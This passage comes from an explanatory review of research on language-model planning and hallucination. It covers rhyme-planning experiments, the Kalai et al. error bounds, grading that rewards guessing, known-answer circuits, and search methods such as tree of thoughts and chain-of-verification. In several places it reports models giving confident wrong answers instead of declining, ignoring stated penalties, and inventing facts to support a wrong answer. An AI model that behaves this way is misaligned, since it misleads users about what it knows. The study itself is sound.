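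A model may also rhyme well without a plan. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Google's Gemma-2-2B, which completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word. By the researchers' criteria, the model had improvised, although its couplet worked about as well as Haiku's.

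The same small model sometimes planned when it wrote code. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 because Python indexes start at zero. Before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule, a feature for the "1" that would come eight tokens later was active. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. Across the coding tasks, the model switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next.

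*Where's the Plan?* compared probing with patching in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes at the line break could predict the rhyming word in many of the models, and the signal there grew stronger with size. The researchers then copied hidden states from a prompt with a different rhyme. These are the shares of samples that switched to that rhyme when the states at every layer were replaced, at either the last word of the first line or the line break:

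| Model | Last word | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models, only Gemma-3-27B relied much on the line break. For the other 13, the rate at that position never exceeded 7%, even when a probe could detect the rhyme there. These models seem to have used the rhyming word in the previous line directly whenever they needed it.

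In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme information moved from the word to the line break around layer 30 of 62. Replacing the state at the best single layer changed the rhyme in 63% of samples. Much of this effect came through five attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between tokens. Patching only what these heads copied from the rhyming word changed the rhyme in 57% of samples. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and the rate at the best layer varied from 40% to 90% across pairs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the contrast with the other models is too large for that uncertainty to explain.

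Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reached a more positive conclusion, calling implicit planning "a universal mechanism". Steering at the end of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, though less reliably in those that were worst at rhyming. It also changed the words before the rhyme. Without steering, Gemma2 9B completed one couplet with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words ending in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

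To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply a new last word. For example, the model might see only "And stood for years, enduring every", from a line that originally ended in "trick". Without the first line, it could not look up the rhyme. All the models still produced a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words of the second line must have made such a word more likely.

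The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, so their models could still recover the rhyme from it even if they had prepared poorly during the second line. Removing the first line makes small amounts of preparation easier to detect, and a model can beat chance without planning reliably. The preparation may also have been brief. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carried most of the steering effect in the couplets they analysed. The heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually affected the choice of words only near the end of the second line.

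Maar and colleagues found a similar pattern in answers to questions. When they steered models at the question mark towards a noun that takes "a", the models used "an" less often, before they had written any noun. This happened in all 23 models, including some far smaller than the one that passed Hanna and Ameisen's article test. Evidently, a small model's planned noun can influence which article it uses without being strong enough to make it choose the right one.

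Both groups found more planning in larger models, and two methods support the Gemma result. Maar and colleagues could strongly steer the rhyme at the line break only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. No one has explained why these models use the line break while others of similar or greater size do not.

### Preparation or reuse

Poems and articles are special cases because the rules of rhyme and grammar tie an early choice to a particular later word. In ordinary text, a model's information about later words may be a by-product of predicting the next one. Wu and colleagues called this explanation "breadcrumbs" and contrasted it with "pre-caching", where a model computes something specifically for later use.

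Wu and colleagues measured the difference by changing how models learn. In ordinary training, an error at a later token also adjusts the computations at earlier tokens, which can train the model to prepare for later tokens. Wu and colleagues blocked these adjustments in what they called myopic training, so each position learned only to predict its own next token. Later positions could still use whatever the earlier ones had computed, but the earlier ones had not been trained to help them.

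Myopic training, which does not teach a model to prepare for later tokens, only slightly worsened the predictions of a small GPT-2 model. The model's loss, which is lower when it gives the correct next token a higher probability, was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could see only the current token had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the reduction in loss from seeing earlier text. In Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap in loss between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size. Ordinary transformers also learned to prepare on an artificial task that required it, while myopic ones did badly.

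In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained very small models on simple children's stories and found a larger gap than the earlier study, with a loss of 3.29 for myopic models and 2.53 for ordinary ones. Simple grammatical features developed about equally well in both kinds of model. The two studies used different models and texts and blocked the training signal in slightly different ways, so their gaps aren't directly comparable.

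Even a large gap doesn't mean that the model plans words. Many useful circuits need an earlier position to record information for later, such as which token came just before it, and myopic training gives a model no reason to record it. Recording this information helps with later predictions but doesn't involve deciding what the text will say.

Rofin and colleagues therefore tested the link with lookahead directly in Gemma 2 2B. They estimated whether each feature mainly affected the next token or later ones. They then trained a simple predictor to guess tokens up to five positions further ahead from the hidden states, and checked which features it relied on. If the model's lookahead came from deliberate preparation, the features with the most influence on later tokens should have been the most useful to the predictor. They were less useful than the features that mainly affected the next token.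 Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

This result is consistent with texts tending to stay on one topic. In a passage about tax, features for tax help to predict both the next word and a word five tokens later, without any plan for either. But the result is an average over many features in a small model, so it could easily miss a plan that occurs only at the end of a line of verse. The features with the most influence on later tokens were often related to code and formal structure, the same areas in which Nainani and colleagues found planning in a model of the same size and family.

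### How far ahead models represent their text

In ordinary text, a model's information about exact later words seems to run out quickly. As a control for its rhyme experiments, *Where's the Plan?* trained probes on passages from a large general collection of text. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a baseline that used only each token's overall frequency. This held at every layer of all three models tested. In the couplets, probes predicted the rhyming word far better, even though it also came about eight tokens after the line break on average. The models had information about a specific word that far ahead when the form of the text required it.

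These simple probes may have missed information that the models stored in a more complex form. Exact words are also hard to predict, since a model could represent what a sentence will be about without representing its wording. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) looked for this less specific information in Llama 3.2 3B by trying to reconstruct the next paragraph from the hidden states at a paragraph break.

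The better method produced text about as similar to the real paragraph as a continuation by a model that saw only the paragraph's first five tokens. It got the general subject area right in 76% of cases but recovered details with supporting facts in only 3%. An attempt to decode an outline of the whole reply from its starting point did worse, finding the subject more than half the time but few of the details.

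In a further test with Gemma 2 9B, the model wrote paragraphs on pairs of unrelated topics, such as blockchain followed by Mayan architecture. The second topic was barely detectable until the paragraph break, where it became clear. The model seems to have turned to the next topic when it needed to write about it. Pochinkov and colleagues define planning as the presence of decodable information. By Hanna and Ameisen's stricter standard, these results therefore show what a model represents about its future text, but not that it is following a plan.

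The planning horizon also depends on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small transformers on different kinds of sequence and measured how much information their hidden states before an answer contained about the internal states that would later produce each token. On sentences from an artificial grammar, where most constraints come from nearby tokens, this information fell to about a fifth of its initial level after ten tokens. When the models had to find a path between two points in a graph, it stayed high for later steps. On short paths, the initial states contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, as we might expect from a model that works backwards from the goal.

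These graphs had two correct paths and a decoy. When a model solved a graph with short paths, its initial hidden states contained 7.6 times as much information about the correct path it did not take as about the decoy. For longer paths, the ratio was only about 1.5. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that the models retain information about alternative solutions, though the measurements don't show whether the models compare them before choosing.

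### Planned words and true statements

Language models sometimes plan ahead when choosing a token, but usually by only a few words, and whether they do so depends on the model's size, its family and the task. The second premise of the causal claim is therefore false if it means that models never look ahead internally, but it may still hold for most of the openings that lead to false statements.

The rhyme experiments can't settle this. Haiku's "rabbit" features helped it write a line that rhymed and made sense, but the line didn't have to be true. A model could plan a false biography in the same way. If GPT-4 had represented "John P. Hale" before it wrote "Yes", and that representation had caused both the "Yes" and the name, GPT-4 would have met both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions and still given a false answer.

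Planning may even help a model fabricate. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, a model invented facts to support a wrong answer. Maar and colleagues count this kind of reasoning as planning because the answer forms inside the model first and then shapes the text that leads up to it.

To avoid a false statement by looking ahead, a model would have to represent the likely ending, detect that it was false or unsupported, and change the opening as a result. Some models have features that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, which might help with detection. But the rhyme and article experiments did not test whether such features change the opening.

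The problem about the dogs comes closest to such a test. A model that writes "there is" before "1" has chosen an opening that fits the correct answer, and the larger Qwen-3 models did this every time. However, the prompt contained all the facts they needed, and finding the answer took one subtraction. A question about where a senator went to college doesn't include the relevant facts, and a model may have to search through many people before it can choose "Yes" or "No" as its first word.

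## Hallucinations that lookahead would not prevent

A model could in principle run through every senator it has learned about before answering "Yes" or "No", but it could still be wrong if it had never learned where some of them studied. Several explanations of hallucination involve problems like this, where the order of writing matters little or not at all. A model may never have learned the fact, or its developers may have rewarded guessing. It may also mistake a familiar name for a known answer, or fail to retrieve a fact it has stored.

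### Facts with no pattern to learn

A model can learn spelling from examples and apply it to new sentences because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, so learning a million of them doesn't help a model work out another. Kalai and colleagues compare this to training a program to tell a pet's birthday from its photograph, which would produce errors however advanced the program was.

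They turned the idea into a theorem about pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. The theorem compares writing valid statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are false ones chosen at random. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of plausible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

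$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta$$

Here err is the chance that the model writes a false statement, $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is the share of the test it gets wrong, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures poor calibration as the difference between how often the model writes statements to which it gives a probability above the threshold and how often the same statements occur in the training text. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because a model with a large $\delta$ could improve its predictions just by rescaling those probabilities.

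If a model has never seen a particular person's birthday, it might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as false. It is wrong only about the true date, which makes up half the test, so its test error is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

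For a large collection of facts such as birthdays, the share that appear only once in training sets a minimum error rate. Suppose the training text states 1,000 birthdays, and 200 of these are for people whose birthdays appear nowhere else in it. A method devised by Alan Turing estimates about a 20% chance that the next birthday statement would be about someone new. The model can only guess that person's birthday, so if it gives dates as often as the training text does, it should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays.

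The exact bound includes some corrections. If $s$ is the share of training examples whose question appears once, $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and $N$ is the number of examples, then with a probability of at least 99%

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;s-\frac{2}{m}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}-\delta$$

With 100 million examples, 364 wrong dates per person, perfect calibration and a share of 20%, the minimum error rate is 18%. With only 1,000 examples, the corrections are larger than the share, so the bound gives no useful minimum. Kalai and colleagues note that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely corroborated the relationship. The relationship also fits the fact that models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since capitals appear many times in training. Invented references are harder to explain this way, because other texts usually mention a published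 paper more than once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these may occur because a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database.

The argument for a minimum error rate does not depend on the model writing from left to right. In their 2025 version, Kalai and colleagues state that the analysis "does not rely on properties of next-word prediction". In the 2026 version they blame "next-word pretraining", but their proof still uses only the probability of each complete response. A model that wrote a whole sentence at once, or chose the date before the name, would have the same minimum error rate if it were equally well calibrated. They also accept, in the 2025 version, that a model's architecture can add errors above this minimum.

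The theorem also applies only to models that match their training text. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would predict text poorly. The theorem therefore explains why a newly pretrained model invents birthdays, but not why a chatbot still does so after its developers have trained it to be honest.

### The incentive to guess

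Kalai and colleagues explain the persistence of hallucination by the way developers grade models. Suppose a right answer scores 1, declining to answer scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-k$. If the model's best answer has a probability $c$ of being right, its expected score is

$$c-k(1-c)$$

This is above zero, and so better than declining, when

$$c>\frac{k}{1+k}$$

A penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading has no penalty, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Guessing a birthday at random has an expected score of 1/365 under ordinary grading and about −0.99 with a penalty of 1. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth could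 score it below a reply containing some factual errors.

They also tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They gave each model the question alone in one run and told it never to decline to answer in another.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
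| GPT-5-mini | Never decline | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Never decline | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

o4-mini gave more right answers than GPT-5-mini when neither model had instructions. But with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, o4-mini would have scored −56.2 points and GPT-5-mini −4.8.

GPT-5-mini's results also help separate guessing from a lack of lookahead. The instruction more than tripled its error rate without changing its stored knowledge or the order in which it writes. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so GPT-5-mini had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. A model can therefore avoid many hallucinations by declining, even if it still writes one token at a time.

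Other tests also show that models differ widely in this respect. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 each answered 39% of the questions correctly. On the rest, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer 81% of the time and Grok 4 64% of the time. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised test from October 2026, the lowest such rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A model could get 0% by declining every question, so this rate means little without the number of right answers. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score for right answers minus wrong ones, at 54, and a rate of 11%, which together imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly.

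But incentives cannot be the whole explanation. When Kalai and colleagues told four leading models that the grading was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 for each wrong answer, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. The models either overestimated their chances of being right or failed to act on the stated rules. The evidence that grading led models to guess is also indirect. In a post about the work, Kalai and colleagues say that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", but encourage developers to build models that guess. Penalising wrong answers during training would test that link more directly.

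### When a familiar name passes for a known answer

To decline at the right times, a model needs some internal sign that it lacks the answer. Lindsey and colleagues looked for one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the format of a conversation, and it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked the same thing as a user's question, it apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure by that name.

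In conversations, "can't answer" features appear to be active by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When Haiku is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name activates features for known people and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku replies "Basketball". The circuit affects the opening of the reply, so Haiku can sometimes decline a question it has no answer to without first starting an answer.

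The researchers tested this account by changing the features' activity. When they strengthened the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make it decline the question about Jordan. Many interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

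A hallucination that occurred without any intervention suggests how the circuit can fail. When Haiku was asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, one of the researchers who ran the study. Karpathy's name weakly activated several of the known-answer features, although Haiku evidently had no reliable answer. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to name a paper by Karpathy too.

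Haiku seems to have mistaken its familiarity with Karpathy for a sign that it could name one of his papers, and this appears to be why it began "One notable paper by Andrej Karpathy is". That opening committed it to giving a title, and a well-known paper in his field was a plausible but wrong guess.

Familiar associations can also lead a model to a wrong answer even when it has not misjudged how much it knows. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, argue that hallucinations occur when a model's associations with a wrong answer outweigh those with the right one. In their example, OLMo-7B was completing a text about a successful singer who was born in New York and whose name began with "El". The right answer was Elvis Crespo, but the model wrote the name of Elton John, who was born in England. Adding that the singer had never watched *The Lion King* made the model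 even more likely to name Elton John, because he wrote songs for the film.

"El" could still have led to the right name, so starting with it did not force the error. A search that ranked complete names by the same associations would still rank Elton John first. However, Sun and colleagues' framework also covers snowballing, since a model's own false statement can strengthen its association with further false ones. The framework describes many kinds of hallucination in the same terms but does not show how common each is.

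### Facts that a model stores but cannot retrieve

A model may answer wrongly because it lacks a fact or because it can't retrieve one it has stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases using 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club.

The study tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage up to the point where the answer appeared, then asking it to complete the passage or answer a question about it. The fact counted as stored if the model was right in more than half of its gradable replies to either task. It counted as known if the model passed the same threshold on four questions without the passage. Two asked for the fact in its original direction, such as where Oasis first played, and two reversed it, such as who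 first played at the Boardwalk.

The strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts. Reasoning reduced that share to 11% or 12%. Fewer than 5% of replies were partial answers, refusals or otherwise ungradable, so most of the failures were false answers. The test is strict, since a model had to answer all four questions reliably to count as knowing a fact.

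Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited. Some errors that look like the result of sparse training data may therefore be failures of recall. But even the least visited Wikipedia page is more prominent than a birthday that appears in one obituary, so the results don't show that models have stored nearly everything people ask about.

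Reversed questions caused a similar problem. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When the models could choose from several answers, the reversed questions were no harder. This suggests a different explanation for some failures like those Kitouni and colleagues found. A model may have learned the connection in both directions but be unable to produce the name unaided.

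Models trained to reason failed to recall some of their stored facts directly. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of these, but at most 20% of the facts the models had not stored. Each question needed only one fact, so the models had little to work out or plan. Calderon and colleagues think the reasoning mainly helped the models find what they had stored. Reasoning before answering can therefore reduce hallucinations without letting a model test where the opening of an answer will lead, so an improvement from reasoning is not by itself evidence for the lookahead explanation.

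### What perfect lookahead would change

A model with perfect lookahead could examine every possible reply and estimate how likely each was to be correct before writing anything. If its training data did not include Adam Kalai's birthday, it would find 365 dates, each with a 1/365 chance of being right, and more searching would not improve those odds. Under right-or-wrong grading, it would still choose a date over "I don't know", because a guess has a small chance of earning a point and "I don't know" has none. A penalty of just over 1/364 of a point for wrong answers would make "I don't know" the better choice. Lookahead can therefore prevent this hallucination only if the model also has a reason to prefer admitting that it doesn't know.

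Real searches are also limited to the replies they generate. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports cases in which a model could rank the right answer above every wrong one, yet did not produce it in 1,000 attempts. A search over those attempts could not have chosen the right answer. Giving the model a list of candidates might have worked, as it did with the reversed questions.

Missing knowledge does not explain snowballing, though failed recall could explain some of it. GPT-4 may have been unable to recall John P. Hale's college while looking for a senator who fitted the question, but able to recall it when asked about Hale by name. Failed recall is a much less natural explanation for the invented flights, because the full list of flights was in the prompt. The incentive to guess may explain why GPT-4 answered "Yes" or "No" instead of admitting uncertainty, but not why it got so many of the same questions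 right when it reasoned first.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same error. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and to give only the number if it knew, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D. Kalai and colleagues attribute the mistake to a poor model, partly because the model receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" rather than as letters. But DeepSeek-V3 also had to commit to a number before it could write the letters out, and it guessed despite being told to answer only if it knew.

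Haiku's false answer about Karpathy could likewise have more than one cause. A simple test is to ask Haiku in a new conversation whether Karpathy wrote the ImageNet paper. If it answers no, the model contained the information needed to reject the title, and checking the title before starting the sentence could have prevented the error. If it answers yes, the same check would have approved the false answer.

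## Trials of reasoning and search before the answer

Developers can add lookahead without retraining a model by having it reason before it answers, try several beginnings and keep the best, or check a draft of its answer. The model's stored knowledge stays the same, so if it makes fewer false statements, it must be using that knowledge better or declining more questions.

### Chain of thought

A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes before its answer. It gives the model more forward passes to work out the answer before committing to one. In the snowballing study, it prevented about 95% of GPT-4's wrong answers.

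But an early step in the reasoning can also commit the model to one line of reasoning, as in the Game of 24. The player has to make 24 from four numbers, using each number once, by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4).

To make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13, a chain of thought might start with 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Then 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24. If it starts with 4 + 9 = 13 instead, the arithmetic is correct, but the opening has a completion value of zero because no combination of the remaining 10, 13 and 13 makes 24.

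*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard games. The model solved 7.3% when it answered directly and 4.0% when it wrote three intermediate equations first. About 60% of its chains had already failed after the first equation. Since 4% succeeded, roughly nine in ten of the chains that survived the first equation must have failed later, so a good first step would not have been enough.

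Reasoning probably helped more with the prime numbers because testing one divisor after another requires no choices. In the Game of 24, every step is a choice, and whether it is right depends on later steps. The flight questions also involved choosing between routes, and they were the ones ChatGPT most often got wrong after reasoning.

### Tree of thoughts

Yao and colleagues' remedy was to have a program explore several partial solutions and drop the bad ones. To set up such a search, a developer makes four decisions:

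1. **What counts as a thought.** It should be short enough for the model to produce several different ones, but long enough to judge. In the Game of 24 it is one equation, and in a crossword it is one word.
2. **How to generate candidates.** The model can list several next thoughts in one reply, which avoids duplicates, or write them independently when there are many possibilities.
3. **How to score them.** A separate prompt asks the same model how promising each partial solution is. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 rated the remaining numbers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", after trying a few sums or noticing that the numbers were too small or too big.
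4. **How to search.** A breadth-first search extends the best few partial solutions at each step. A depth-first search follows the most promising one until it is finished or looks hopeless, then goes back and tries another.

The program looks ahead by explicit search. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, GPT-4 might propose both 13 − 9 and 4 + 9. The program then asks it to rate the numbers each step would leave. If GPT-4 finds a way to make 24 from 4, 4 and 10 but none from 10, 13 and 13, the program keeps 13 − 9 and abandons 4 + 9.

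The program used breadth-first search and kept five partial solutions at each of three steps. It called the model once for the first set of proposals and five times for each of the next two, and it rated every candidate three times. If each proposal call produced eight candidates, the search would need 11 proposal calls and 264 ratings, compared with one call for an ordinary chain of thought.

| Method, using GPT-4 | Games solved |
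|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| One chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Most common answer from 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Up to ten revisions, with the model told when it was wrong | 27% |
| Tree of thoughts, keeping one partial solution | 45% |
| Tree of thoughts, keeping five | 74% |
| At least one right answer among 100 direct answers | 33% |
| At least one right answer among 100 chains | 49% |

The most informative comparison is with the 100 chains. A perfect judge choosing among them would have solved only 49% of the games. The tree search solved 74% and generated fewer tokens per game (about 5,500 compared with 6,700), so more computation alone doesn't explain the improvement. The search still generated about 80 times as many tokens as a single chain. The paper gives a higher price for the tree search than for the 100 chains ($0.74 a game compared with $0.47), although the search used fewer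 prompt and generated tokens, so one of these figures may be wrong.

An ordinary program could solve any of these games by trying every sequence of steps, since there are at most 3,888. So the game is useful mainly for testing whether a model can guide a search.

Crosswords were harder. On 20 small puzzles, depth-first search got 60% of the words right and completed four puzzles, while GPT-4 with a chain of thought got 15.6% of the words right. Without backtracking, the search's share of correct words fell to 20%, so most of the gain depended on backtracking.

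The crosswords also exposed a weakness in the scoring. GPT-4 classified "agend", an obsolete word, as a misspelling of "agenda", and the search sometimes abandoned a correct grid because GPT-4 did not recognise a word in it. Without this pruning, the search correctly solved three puzzles that it had missed with pruning. Pruning still helped overall, since accuracy fell to 41.5% without it.

### The same game without a tree

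Later models can play the Game of 24 without an outside program to manage the search. In *A Fragile Number Sense* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 76% of the games, OpenAI's o3 solved 54% and DeepSeek-R1 solved 47%, all by reasoning in a single reply. All three did much worse on the harder half of the games, where they sometimes reasoned endlessly and made more arithmetic mistakes. *PEA* (2025) selected the 100 games that tree of thoughts had solved least often, and OpenAI's o1 solved 60 of them.

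An older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored even higher with more help from the prompt. *MIRAGE* (2026) prompted it to approach each problem from selected perspectives, and it solved 99.2% of another set of games, using an average of only 1.13 perspectives per game. These studies used different games, so their scores can't be used to rank the models, but they show that a tree search is no longer necessary.

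Researchers have also made tree search more efficient. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports a search that solved 81% of games with 15,300 tokens, fewer than tree of thoughts used in the paper's own comparison run.

Models now do some of their searching inside the chain of thought. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed the options that models considered while they played a game against each other. Models that searched more won more often, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B searched more and won more when set to a higher reasoning effort. The paper presents this as causal evidence that search improves play, but the higher setting also gave the model more tokens for reasoning other than search.

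### From puzzles to factual questions

Failing a puzzle is different from hallucinating, and methods that help models solve puzzles may do little to improve factual accuracy. Yao and colleagues tried a simple tree of thoughts on StrategyQA, which consists of yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge. GPT-4 scored 73% when it answered directly, 82% with a chain of thought and 83% with the tree. They attributed the small gain from the tree to missing knowledge, which more reasoning could not supply.

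Reasoning can change the number of false answers in several ways, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* found by switching it on and off in the same models. These are the results on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right, reasoning off | Right, reasoning on | Wrong, reasoning off | Wrong, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
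| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 24.5% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 77.1% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 29.1% | 48.1% |

With reasoning, GPT-5 gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones, evidently because it could better retrieve what it had stored. Qwen3-8B gave far fewer wrong answers but no more right ones, because it declined more questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more right answers and more wrong ones. A change in how often a model hallucinates therefore doesn't show whether it has become better at finding the right answer.

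Reasoning for longer usually brought little further benefit. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned more on SimpleQA, 95% of its new false answers were to questions it had previously declined to answer.

### Checking a draft

In chain-of-verification, a model checks its own facts before giving a final answer. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. They had the model draft an answer, list questions that would test its claims, answer them, and then revise the draft. In their example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but correctly answered Chicago when asked where she was born.

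They tested the method on Llama 65B, an open model from Meta. When asked to list people of some profession born in a given city, the model got only about 17% of the names right, but it correctly answered about 70% of the separate questions about the people it had named. Since about 83% of the names and at most 30% of the answers were wrong, the model gave a wrong name but a right answer about that person in at least 53% of cases, which resembles snowballing.

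Checking reduced the wrong names per question from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also reduced the right ones by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.38. Checking worked better on biographies, where the share of claims that an automatic fact-checker supported rose from 55.9% to 71.4%. The average biography shrank from 16.6 claims to 12.3, so its unsupported claims fell from roughly 7.3 to 3.5, with little loss of supported ones.

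A chain of thought alone did not help with these tasks. When Llama 2 70B Chat reasoned step by step about the lists, it gave 8.92 wrong names per question, up from 3.93.

Chain-of-verification lets a model withdraw a false statement before the user sees it, but the model does not look ahead while it writes the draft. The results also suggest that seeing a draft can lead the model to repeat its mistakes. In biographies, 63.7% of the model's claims were supported when it answered the checking questions without seeing its draft, compared with 60.8% when it could see the draft. Adding a separate step that compared each answer with the draft raised the share to 71.4%, the highest result.

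Some of the improvement probably also comes from easier recall. To answer the original question, the model has to recall a person given a city. For the check, it has to recall the city given the person, which may be easier.

Open questions worked better as checks than yes-or-no questions did. In some examples, ChatGPT's answers agreed with a suggested fact whether or not it was true.

The full method takes a lot of computation for long answers. It calls the model once each to write the draft, list the checking questions and write the final answer, and twice for each question, to answer it and to compare that answer with the draft. With $n$ questions, that is at least $2n+3$ calls, or at least 27 for twelve questions. Many of these calls can run at the same time, which reduces the wait but not the computation.

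### Tree search over sentences

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Think More, Hallucinate Less*, tried to avoid false sentences while the model was still writing. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of a step by playing out many random continuations. Their method, HaluSearch, treats each sentence as a step and repeats four operations:

1. Choose a partial answer to extend, favouring those with high scores and those that the search has rarely visited.
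2. Have the model write ten possible next sentences.
3. Complete the answer five times after each sentence, and have an evaluator rate the completed answers.
4. Give each sentence the average rating of its completions, and update the partial answers that led to it.

The choice in the first operation uses the formula

$$V(s)+w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(p)}{N(s)}}$$

where $V(s)$ is the average rating of partial answer $s$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to it, and $N(p)$ is the number of visits to the partial answer it extends. The weight $w$ controls how much the search favours unexplored options. After at most 20 rounds, the program outputs the sentences with the best ratings.

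The average rating is an estimate of the completion value that uses the evaluator's judgment in place of the truth. For the question "Were unicorns easily caught in medieval times?", some of the model's candidate sentences treated unicorns as real animals. The evaluator rated the sentence saying that they were mythical higher, and the search continued from that sentence to the answer that unicorns don't exist.

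Cheng and colleagues tested two small models on six sets of factual questions. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, Llama 3.1 8B had these percentages of right answers, where the last column is a simple average over all six sets:

| Method | HaluEval-QA | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA | All six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 35.6 | 24.5 | 3.0 | 19.4 |
| Chain of thought | 36.8 | 33.5 | 4.0 | 22.1 |
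| Voting among 20 answers | 35.0 | 39.0 | 6.0 | 24.2 |
| Evaluator picks the best of 20 answers | 37.8 | 43.5 | 5.5 | 27.3 |
| Tree search | 45.4 | 47.5 | 8.5 | 31.5 |

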